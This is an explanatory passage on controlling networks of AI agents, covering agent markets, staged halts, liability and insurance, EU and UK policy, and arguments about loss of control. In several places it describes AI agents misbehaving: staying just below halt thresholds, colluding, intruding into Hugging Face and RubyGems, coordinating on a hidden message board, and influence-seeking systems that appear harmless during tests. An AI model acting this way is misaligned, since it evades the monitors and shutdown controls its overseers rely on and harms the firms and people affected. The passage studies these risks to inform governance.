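| Planned | A test market with invented money | A market whose agents make real purchases through monitored gateways |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade mainly with each other because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that simply take part in existing markets |

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think the world is heading for an open agent economy that nobody planned. They fear that a crash among AI agents, like the stock market's flash crash in 2010, could then spread to the wider economy.

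One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. For example, carriers' agents might use it to bid for delivery slots. If its value collapsed, deliveries would be late, but the carriers' bank accounts would be largely safe.

However, the shop needs real oil. Tomašev and colleagues accept that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", so any useful one needs openings, and harm can pass through them. People could approve whatever goes through, but the number of requests would wear them down, as it does reviewers elsewhere.

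No single firm can decide how sealed off the agent economy is. If one supplier dealt only with agents inside a protected market, customers who wanted a quick order could go to a competitor outside it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem and consider it a major reason an open economy is the likely default. Sealing may be more practical for testing, or in high-risk industries where a regulator can require it of every firm.

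### Safety measures for a whole population of agents

The same group develops the idea further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might first emerge from many specialised agents delegating work to one another, rather than as the single system most safety research assumes. Tests of individual agents could miss abilities that only the group has.

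They propose four layers of protection:

- The market's rules limit what agents can do to each other. They include verified owners, spending penalties, deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves, and automatic halts.
- Each agent has to meet minimum standards before it can enter, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when an authorised person tells it to.
- People and software monitor the whole market, and look for groups of agents whose combined abilities are growing quickly.
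- Law and insurance operate from outside, with rules on liability and limits on how much power one group of agents can gather.

A small tax on every message would discourage agents from overwhelming each other with offers. At a penny a message, an order that needed fourteen messages would cost 14p in tax, while an agent that sent 100,000 offers to wear down a seller would owe £1,000. Halts would come in stages, from slowing down a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity, and people would investigate before trading resumed.

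The layers add less protection if they tend to fail together, and Tomašev and colleagues require the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated. That may be hard to arrange if the agents, their monitors and the AI judges that decide who loses a deposit all run on the same few families of models.

Agents might also learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger a halt. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping some thresholds secret and changing them. But an honest supplier then couldn't tell whether a busy Saturday would shut it down.

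The scheme also poses a political risk, because whoever controls the body that runs the register of owners, holds the deposits and orders the halts could use it against competitors or switch the protections off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that many of their measures still need development. They report no experiment that tests the whole scheme, so it is best treated as a design to try in small markets first.

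### Stopping a service that others need

Anyone who halts an agent assumes that stopping it is safe. If the shop switches off its restocking agent, staff can place the 200 weekly orders by hand. At five minutes each, this takes nearly 17 hours, which is a nuisance. But if the payment company stops its agent, thousands of shops, including many whose orders were normal, may be unable to pay their suppliers.

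A halt can also leave work half finished. If the halt comes after the lorry leaves but before the payment, the supplier has sent £2,000 of oil without being paid. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want procedures for restarting safely, and a record of every job an agent has passed to others, so that a halt reaches those jobs too.

Reid and colleagues describe how, without such a record, the agents that a supervising agent created carry on with nobody in charge of them after it stops. They propose a shutdown signal that passes down the chain, and a time limit after which each agent stops unless someone renews it. Both are straightforward within one company, but the shop has no authority to shut down the carrier's agent.

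The firms could make stopping less harmful by preparing a simpler way to keep operating. For instance, the shop might repeat last week's order for basic goods, and the payment company might process only payments to established suppliers. They would also need to practise using these backups, because one that nobody has used for two years may not work.

### When a harm passes through several firms

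Suppose the supplier runs out of olive oil, and its sales agent offers a blend that contains sesame oil. Some people are dangerously allergic to sesame.

1. The supplier's product database, which another company makes, lists the blend as a type of olive oil.
2. The sales agent offers it as an equivalent product.
3. The restocking agent accepts it because the category and price match.
4. The shop uses the oil in its salads, and another of its agents reuses the old ingredient label.

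A customer eats a salad and falls ill. Any of the three companies could have prevented the illness, and each can say it relied on information from someone else.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why it can be hard to establish what caused such a harm. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but not show which step was decisive, or there may be no decisive step because several reasonable actions caused the harm together. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the third case the only accurate answer is that the whole group caused the harm. Even when investigators identify an agent, they may not find an accountable person, for example because several people share its login.

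Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, in which control, knowledge and responsibility are split among so many parties that nobody has all three. They find that the EU's AI Act doesn't solve it. The makers of the tools that agents use, such as the product database, are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

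Firms that know each other can settle many questions of responsibility by contract. The shop and the supplier could agree in one sentence who pays for a repeated order. But the customer who ate the salad has no contract with the supplier or the database company. Legal rules have to determine who compensates that customer, and they can do so even if investigators never agree on a single cause.

### Liability, insurance and incident reports

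| Approach | When a firm pays | What it encourages | Main weakness in an agent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | When its lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Precautions that a court would expect | The evidence is in several firms' private records |
| Strict liability | When its product or activity caused the harm, however careful it was | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | The law has to choose which firm pays |
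| Insurance | It pays premiums, and the insurer pays for covered harm | Precautions that the insurer rewards or requires | One shared flaw can produce many claims at once |
| Mandatory incident reports | Only if it breaks the duty to report | Learning from other firms' failures | Reports don't compensate anyone |

One common way to judge fault comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. If an allergen check costs a supplier £1,000 a year and prevents £3,000 of expected harm, the supplier is at fault for skipping it. If the supplier does run the check, it owes nothing for the rare cases the check misses, and the victims bear those losses.

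Strict liability would make the supplier pay for those cases too. The supplier would then have a reason to look for better precautions than a court would require, and to use the agent less if the remaining harm exceeded the benefit. Many countries already apply strict liability to defective products.

This rule is especially useful when outsiders can't inspect an agent. Under fault liability, the customer may have to use the supplier's own records to prove that the supplier was careless. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, adds that courts struggle to decide what was foreseeable when an opaque agent acts against its designer's intentions. Under strict liability, the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to show what caused the illness.

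It also leaves open which firm should pay. One solution is to make the shop compensate the customer and let it recover the money from the supplier and the database company. This spares the customer a long investigation, but a small shop might go bankrupt before it recovered anything. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single body without singling out an employee. But unlike a company, a group of agents from several firms cooperating on one order has no assets or registered address of its own.

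The ITU report also mentions proposals to reduce liability for deployers that record and disclose what their agents do. This would give firms a reason to keep the records that investigators need. But a firm can keep detailed records and still be careless, so the reduction should be small enough that firms still have a reason to take precautions.

Insurance helps ensure there is money to pay victims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £20,000 through its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or £2 million, and will rarely see more than 120. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, there will be no claims in most years and £200 million of claims about once a century. The average is the same, but an insurer that kept only enough money for a normal year would fail when all the shops claimed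 at once. To reduce this risk, it could limit how many of its customers use the same model, or refuse to cover failures of the model itself.

Tomašev and colleagues hope insurers will also act as a kind of regulator by charging higher premiums for riskier agents and refusing to cover those without basic controls. To do this, insurers need loss records, which are scarce for new technology and go out of date when agents change.

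Incident reports could supply some of that information, and they can also reveal patterns that individual firms can't see. A shop that receives eighty cases of oil may blame a clerical error, but fifty similar reports would point to a fault in how agents handle repeated orders. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes central incident reporting and public registration of agents, the latter modelled on ship tracking.

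Liability can discourage firms from reporting their own mistakes, because a report may help someone sue them. American aviation deals with a related problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar scheme for AI agents could keep a firm's report out of court while still allowing people to sue the firm using other evidence.

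### What the 2026 proposals would change

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's rules fit products that stay much the same after sale, and that agents do not stay the same. They also find a gap in Article 14's duty of human oversight, because the Act doesn't clearly require firms that use high-risk systems to carry out the oversight measures their designers set. They want regulators to monitor how agents behave in use, rely less on pre-sale reports, and combine the information that different firms already have to submit. They also recommend looking to contract law, liability law and financial regulation, but leave the details to later work.

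Regulators would need staff for this. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, in six units, only two of which deal with the rules on agents. Experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed a staff of 200 to implement the AI Act. Citizens have no right to sue under the Act, so the customer with the allergy would have to rely on other laws.

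The main contribution of the framework by Reid and colleagues is to identify who can apply each control. A company that runs all the agents in a system can cap, narrow or stop any of them. Firms that share a marketplace can write cooling-off periods, dispute procedures and incident reporting into its rules. When an agent deals with strangers on the open internet, its owner can decide only whom it deals with, how much to risk and when to withdraw. A shop could allow £2,000 orders from its regular supplier and £100 orders from a seller it had never used. The framework makes no policy recommendations, but it suggests that governments might be needed where neither a single firm nor a voluntary group can act.

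A memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, is closer to a policy programme for governments. It came out of a Paris workshop of 40 experts, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* lists five areas for action: identifying agents, testing how they interact, monitoring them continuously with automatic containment, reporting incidents before they spread, and using liability, insurance and public purchasing to reward careful firms.

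All three proposals call for information or controls that extend beyond one firm, but none establishes a body with the authority to gather that information or apply those controls. A new regulator may not come soon. In September 2026 the G20, a group of major economies, backed the U.S. preference for existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Existing regulators usually cover one industry each, while the olive oil order passes through food, transport and payments.

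### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
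- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these would require people to be able to notice trouble and intervene, but not to approve or read every step. Caps, alerts and delays can support this. But if the compact required a guarantee that AI does what people want, no current developer could meet it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, which advises the British government, told Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

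The compact mainly responds to the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction, so its second and third guardrails concern the companies that develop models and don't mention the firms that connect agents to one another. Even if providers A and B both reported their incidents and passed independent checks, the shop could still receive eighty cases. To apply the first guardrail to the whole order, the four firms would need linked records, someone responsible for watching the combined result, and a way to stop the order at all four firms. The guardrails don't include spending caps, compulsory insurance or a rule about who pays for harm.

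The details may change, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A separate British bill would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. The reporting rule would not apply to a mistaken order between two agents, because that is not an attack. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Until then, a British shop that wants to limit its agent's losses, or establish who pays for them, has to rely on its own software, its contracts and existing law.

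## Whether dependence without inspection becomes loss of control

The shop's owner can still switch off the restocking agent, but would then have to spend about 17 hours a week ordering stock manually. Some researchers fear that people could lose this option across a whole economy as firms hand more work to agents that nobody can fully inspect. Others think people can rely heavily on networks of these agents and still direct them. Much of their disagreement is about measurable facts, but this is easy to miss when "loss of control" has no fixed meaning.

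### What loss of control means

People have lost control of a network when they could not change what it does even if they agreed to. Depending on it means only that they would be much worse off without it. A patient can depend completely on a ventilator that a nurse can still adjust. A computer worm can keep spreading long after everybody wants it gone, even though nobody depends on it.

People can lose control of a network while they are still content with it. If its faults are hard to see, they may be content for years and not discover that they can't change it until they first try. A lack of inspection can hide this loss of control, though it doesn't itself cause it.

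People who agree on a change also need a way to make it happen. Suppose every shop wishes that restocking agents would stop stockpiling oil, but any shop that stopped alone would run out. People still have control if a regulator can set a limit for all the shops, but they have lost it if nobody has that authority, even though every owner has an off switch. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms.

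Other definitions of loss of control include harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some event triggers a catastrophe. Separating loss of control from harm is clearer, because a network that no one controls might still serve people well, and a network can ruin people even when they fully control it.

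### Grids, markets and olive oil

Almost everyone depends on the electricity grid without inspecting it. But Britain, which got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012, decided to give up coal power and closed its last coal-fired station in 2024. Engineers can lose control of a grid for hours in a blackout, when one failure triggers the next faster than they can respond, but they have plans for restarting it.

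Financial markets are a harder case. Authorities can stop them, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months when war broke out in 1914. But in September 1992 the British government spent billions trying to hold up the pound and failed. This was not loss of control in the sense used here, because the traders selling pounds wanted the opposite result. A government that loses to other people has a political or economic problem, with or without machines.

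In the olive oil example, the owner depends on the agent but still has control, because the owner can switch it off, change its limits or telephone the supplier. The owner would lose that control if the supplier closed its telephone line, the staff forgot how to order, and every other supplier sold only to agents. Switching off the agent would still be possible, but it would leave the shop with nothing to sell.

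Whether people have lost control also depends on how long a change takes and how much it costs. The shop could replace its agent in a day, while Britain took more than a decade to give up coal. A claim that people have lost control is therefore much clearer if it includes which change they want, how soon they need it and how much they would pay.

### Christiano on measurable goals

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people could lose control without any sudden attack by a machine. The first half of his argument concerns goals:

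1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime. It works badly for goals they can't, such as actually preventing crime.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try an enormous number of strategies against a measurable goal.
3. Companies, police forces and governments use measures such as profit or citizens' sense of security to stand for what people want. AI systems find ways to improve the measure that people would reject, such as suppressing complaints.
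4. At first people notice and correct this. As the system grows more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for them, so they hand that job to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable.
5. What people intend then has less and less effect on what happens.

The restocking agent could fail in this way on a small scale. If the shop judges it by how rarely a shelf is empty, an order for forty cases of olive oil would rate well.

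The fourth step is the most doubtful. People can correct a system without fully understanding it. The shop's owner, for example, can plant errors and count how many an AI reviewer catches. But this works only for errors that someone can recognise, and Christiano expects uncertainty about whether things are going wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and there might be no single moment when everyone saw that the system had failed them.

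The second half of the argument is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence would have a reason to score well, because people use high-scoring systems more. Tests for good behaviour would then favour systems that merely seem harmless. Christiano imagines that many such systems could fail together during a war or a serious cyberattack, once people could no longer recover from such a failure. In a less dramatic version, military leaders give an order and it isn't carried out.

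That last case fits the definition exactly. However, Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He adds that training changes systems gradually, so early attempts to gain influence might be too clumsy to succeed.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front.

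His main example is a story about companies:

1. Firms adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another, because they can all make deals quickly. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
3. They sell people a great wealth of cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that they do harm.
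4. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing, and even the firms' own boards can't tell whether they still serve people.
5. People eventually realise "with collective certainty" that the firms' aims conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them.

Critch tells the story three ways. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries have to loosen their own rules or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, so he blames competitive pressure more than any particular company or machine.

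The story doesn't show that competition alone would produce this ending. A fully automated firm whose software really served its shareholders could trade just as fast as the others and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. For people to lose control, the software must also have the wrong aims, or the firms must do damage that their owners don't pay for. Critch recommends working on both the agents and the competitive pressure. His stories are not evidence that any version will happen, but they are a good test of proposed safeguards, because a safeguard that prevents only the first version is probably too narrow.

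### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think it matters more, though it is less visible, that firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

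Their argument has four main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot function without them.
2. As AI does more of the work, they need people less, so this source of influence weakens.
3. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Rich companies can influence laws, for instance, and new laws can make them richer.

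Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, citizens no longer starve, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

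The historical evidence is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners also have considerable political influence in many countries, although most no longer work. The comparison is imperfect because those countries still need other people's labour, and no state has yet been able to run with almost no human labour.

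### What the three arguments share

The arguments differ in emphasis but rely on the same three premises.

| Premise | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition rewards delegation to AI | States that slow down fall behind | Firms and countries that automate less fall behind | Firms with strict human oversight lose to those without it |
| Measurable goals displace real ones | Profit and reported safety stand in for welfare | Cheap goods make harm hard to prove | AI pursues existing bad incentives more effectively |
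| Human influence depends on participation | Human reasoning can no longer compete | Automated firms need nothing from people | Firms and states stop needing workers and taxpayers |

These premises make it easier to predict that firms will delegate more decisions to AI systems than to predict how far they will go. Firms might become more competitive by delegating 95% of their decisions but less competitive if they delegate the rest, for example because customers want a person to be responsible.

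Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Christiano and Kulveit et al. do consider resistance, but expect it to fail. Jedlička thinks people would organise against these changes and could slow or reverse them, but he also expects that fear of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists.

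### When restrained agents lose

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, apply the first premise to the agents themselves. In their opening story, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while ten carry on and return with fish. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

Their "unruly swarms" are populations of agents whose joint behaviour remains unpredictable even when each agent is well behaved. They want researchers to work as hard on the rules and incentives around agents as on the agents themselves, because any open network will contain some agents that ignore restraints.

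Two small calculations show how much depends on those rules. Suppose the ratio of unrestrained boats to restrained ones rises by 10% each season, as owners copy whoever earns more. Starting from ten and ninety, the unrestrained boats become the majority in the 24th season. Now suppose that ignoring a warning earns a boat £1,000 and that the fine is £5,000. Carrying on then pays only if the chance of a fine is below

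£1,000 / £5,000 = 20%.

Partial inspectability lowers that chance. If the harbourmaster sees one boat in twenty, the fine has to exceed £20,000 to have the same effect.

Bariach and Law write that agents will operate without fines or reputations to constrain them. That claim is too strong for the olive oil trade, where the supplier has a name, a contract and a customer to lose, but it is much closer to the truth for an anonymous seller in a public directory.

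### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of agents with aims of their own. He describes AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task, and agents as just one kind of product that the services can create. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains how people would stay in charge:

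1. Several AI systems propose competing plans for a project.
2. Other AI systems look for faults in the plans, and people choose one.
3. Specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, each with a fixed budget and limited authority.
4. Monitors report problems, and people revise the plan.

Large organisations already work roughly like this. No one who helped build a spacecraft understood all of it or needed to. Drexler argues that a system with a bounded task has no reason to gather power, since doing the job well means finishing it with few resources. He also expects collusion to be difficult if systems have opposing roles, such as planner and critic.

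Drexler disputes the premise about competition. He writes in one section heading that competitive pressures "provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems", and in another he calls effective human oversight a source of value. This is plausible for slow decisions, since people who take a day to choose a plan for a hundred-day project add only 1% to its length. But if they take a day to approve a ten-second trade, they make it thousands of times longer. His case is therefore strong for deciding what a shop should sell, but weak for approving each payment it makes.

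Some owners would like an agent that makes as much money as it can without supervision, and Drexler's approach is less useful to them. His structure also needs a designer, but nobody designed the network that joins the shop, the supplier, the carrier and the payment company.

The evidence on collusion is mixed. In the study of teams with private information, agents colluded in markets only when researchers prompted them to. But the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion coordinated even though they were supposed to work separately. Separation can therefore fail, though this case doesn't show that it usually does.

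Drexler doesn't claim that his approach is safe by default. He lists many risks, including addictive products and help for criminals, and accepts that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues make a related case for combining agents in ways that people can follow, while limiting what each agent can do and spend.

### Institutions and resilience

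The second opposing view depends more on the world around AI than on how AI is designed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will be slowed by how long people and organisations take to change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years.

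They draw several conclusions:

- Institutions such as courts, professions and regulators are a source of stability, although many need serious reform.
- Making models behave well is only one defence among many.
- Resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, is the most neglected defence and should become central.

In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Britain's move away from coal supports the comparison, because an elected institution changed a system that everyone needed.

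Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who focus on slowing AI down, saying they often share the AI companies' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and protect them for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Their view answers the arguments for concern only if institutions keep enough power to act. Slow change gives people time to notice a problem, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about changes that weaken the institutions themselves. Removing bottlenecks can also reduce human control, because some bottlenecks are the points at which a person can say no. For example, better data can make a clinical trial faster without changing who controls it, whereas removing the doctor who can halt the trial takes that control away.

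### A ban on large groups of agents

Davenport's *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) proposes the simpler remedy of outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport, who has co-written a book on business agents, doesn't object to small groups. He argues that agents need human supervision, that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and that the potential for mischief seems to grow with the number of agents.

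Davenport's evidence includes several incidents in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, he lists attacks by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site for sharing code, and on DseWiki, a German programming site, as well as intrusions into Australian government websites. He also cites a paper in which Google DeepMind researchers, following the economist Elinor Ostrom, stress that people can govern a shared resource only if they can monitor it easily. The researchers hope that agents will monitor one another but accept that nobody has yet worked out how. Davenport wants people to do the monitoring, which requires having fewer agents.

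The strongest reason for a ban is that people might lose the ability to change agent networks later, so it is safer to limit them while firms can still do without them. A ban that applied to everyone would also protect careful firms from rivals that run thousands of agents.

Giving up large groups of agents would mean losing considerable benefits. Davenport himself mentions that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had seen data from a researcher who was close to a solution, but the result still shows what a large group can do. Companies would also lose the agents' many ordinary uses in software development.

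Such a law is hard to write well, because one busy agent can give a person more to follow than ten quiet ones. The limit of ten is Davenport's estimate, not an experimental result. A limit on how many agents each owner may run would not affect the olive oil trade, since each firm might have only one agent in a network of many thousands. A limit on the whole network would forbid most trade between agents. If only some countries adopted the ban, they would be in the same position as the ninety boats.

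### Can firms still work without the network?

Both sides should care whether firms keep this ability, because resilience depends on it and the production web becomes unstoppable without it. One way to measure it is the share of normal work a firm can do with its agents switched off. If the shop's staff have ten spare hours a week and need five minutes per order, they can place 120 of the usual 200 orders, or 60%. But if the supplier no longer accepts orders from people, the share is zero however skilled the staff are. Keeping this ability therefore depends partly on other firms.

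Some evidence from before AI agents is encouraging. In 2017 malicious software disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff worked manually for ten days and still handled about 80% of the usual volume. This was possible partly because many of them knew the work and ports still dealt with people.

Recent evidence points the other way but is less direct. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing. Kulveit and colleagues write that firms may stop training people for work they expect to automate, so skills could disappear even before the agents arrive. Studies of skill loss among people who use AI make this more plausible. None of this shows how many firms could operate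 for a week without their agents. A firm could find out by switching its agents off for a day and counting the work it still completed.

### Do people notice faults sooner or later than before?

If people notice faults sooner each year, they have more time to correct them before depending on the faulty system. Christiano's argument implies that noticing faults will become harder as systems grow more complex, while supporters of resilience hope that better monitoring will make it easier.

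Detection has clearly improved for some faults, mostly ones that somebody planted or failures that somebody had already noticed. Anthropic's automated check caught far more planted commands than human testers did, and tools for finding the faulty step in a failed run are far more accurate than they were in 2025.

The record is worse for faults that involve many agents. OpenAI first saw agents using an improvised message board 55 days before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. News reports of the May RubyGems attack didn't appear until September, though people may have noticed it earlier. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, says that when agents that share a model all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like success to a person monitoring them.

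Even a good list of incidents could make detection seem to be improving rapidly when nothing has changed. Suppose half of all faults take a month to find and half take a year, so the average is six and a half months. Among faults that began in the past six months, people can have found only the ones that take a month, so the average delay appears to be one month. Researchers can avoid this error by waiting at least a year before comparing one year's faults with another's, or by planting the same faults each year and timing how long people take to find them.

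### Does competition penalise caution?

All three arguments for concern hold only if competition puts firms that keep people in charge at a disadvantage, and Drexler denies that it does so for important decisions. There is good evidence that caution has drawbacks, since waiting for people slows Anthropic's coding agent and many users have relaxed its permission checks. But this mostly shows that people dislike approving small steps, not that firms lose customers by keeping control of large decisions.

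Some precautions save a firm more than they cost. Holding large orders for half a day costs the shop about £70 a year. If this prevents one £2,000 mistake every ten years, it saves £200 a year on average, and a shop that does it should do slightly better than rivals that don't. When someone else bears the loss, however, competition favours the careless firm unless the law makes it pay for the harm. A carrier that skips a safety check, for example, saves the cost of the check, while the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the carrier.

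The answer therefore probably differs between industries. Critch himself cites research that found races towards both higher and lower safety standards, with patterns that varied by industry. Airlines compete hard on price, but none can gain an advantage by flying without certified pilots, because regulators would ground it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that strict oversight will make firms uncompetitive. Their prediction is most convincing where decisions are fast, harm falls on outsiders and no regulator covers the whole network. To test it, researchers could follow similar firms for several years, comparing those that keep human approval for major decisions with those that drop it on costs, losses and how many stay in business.
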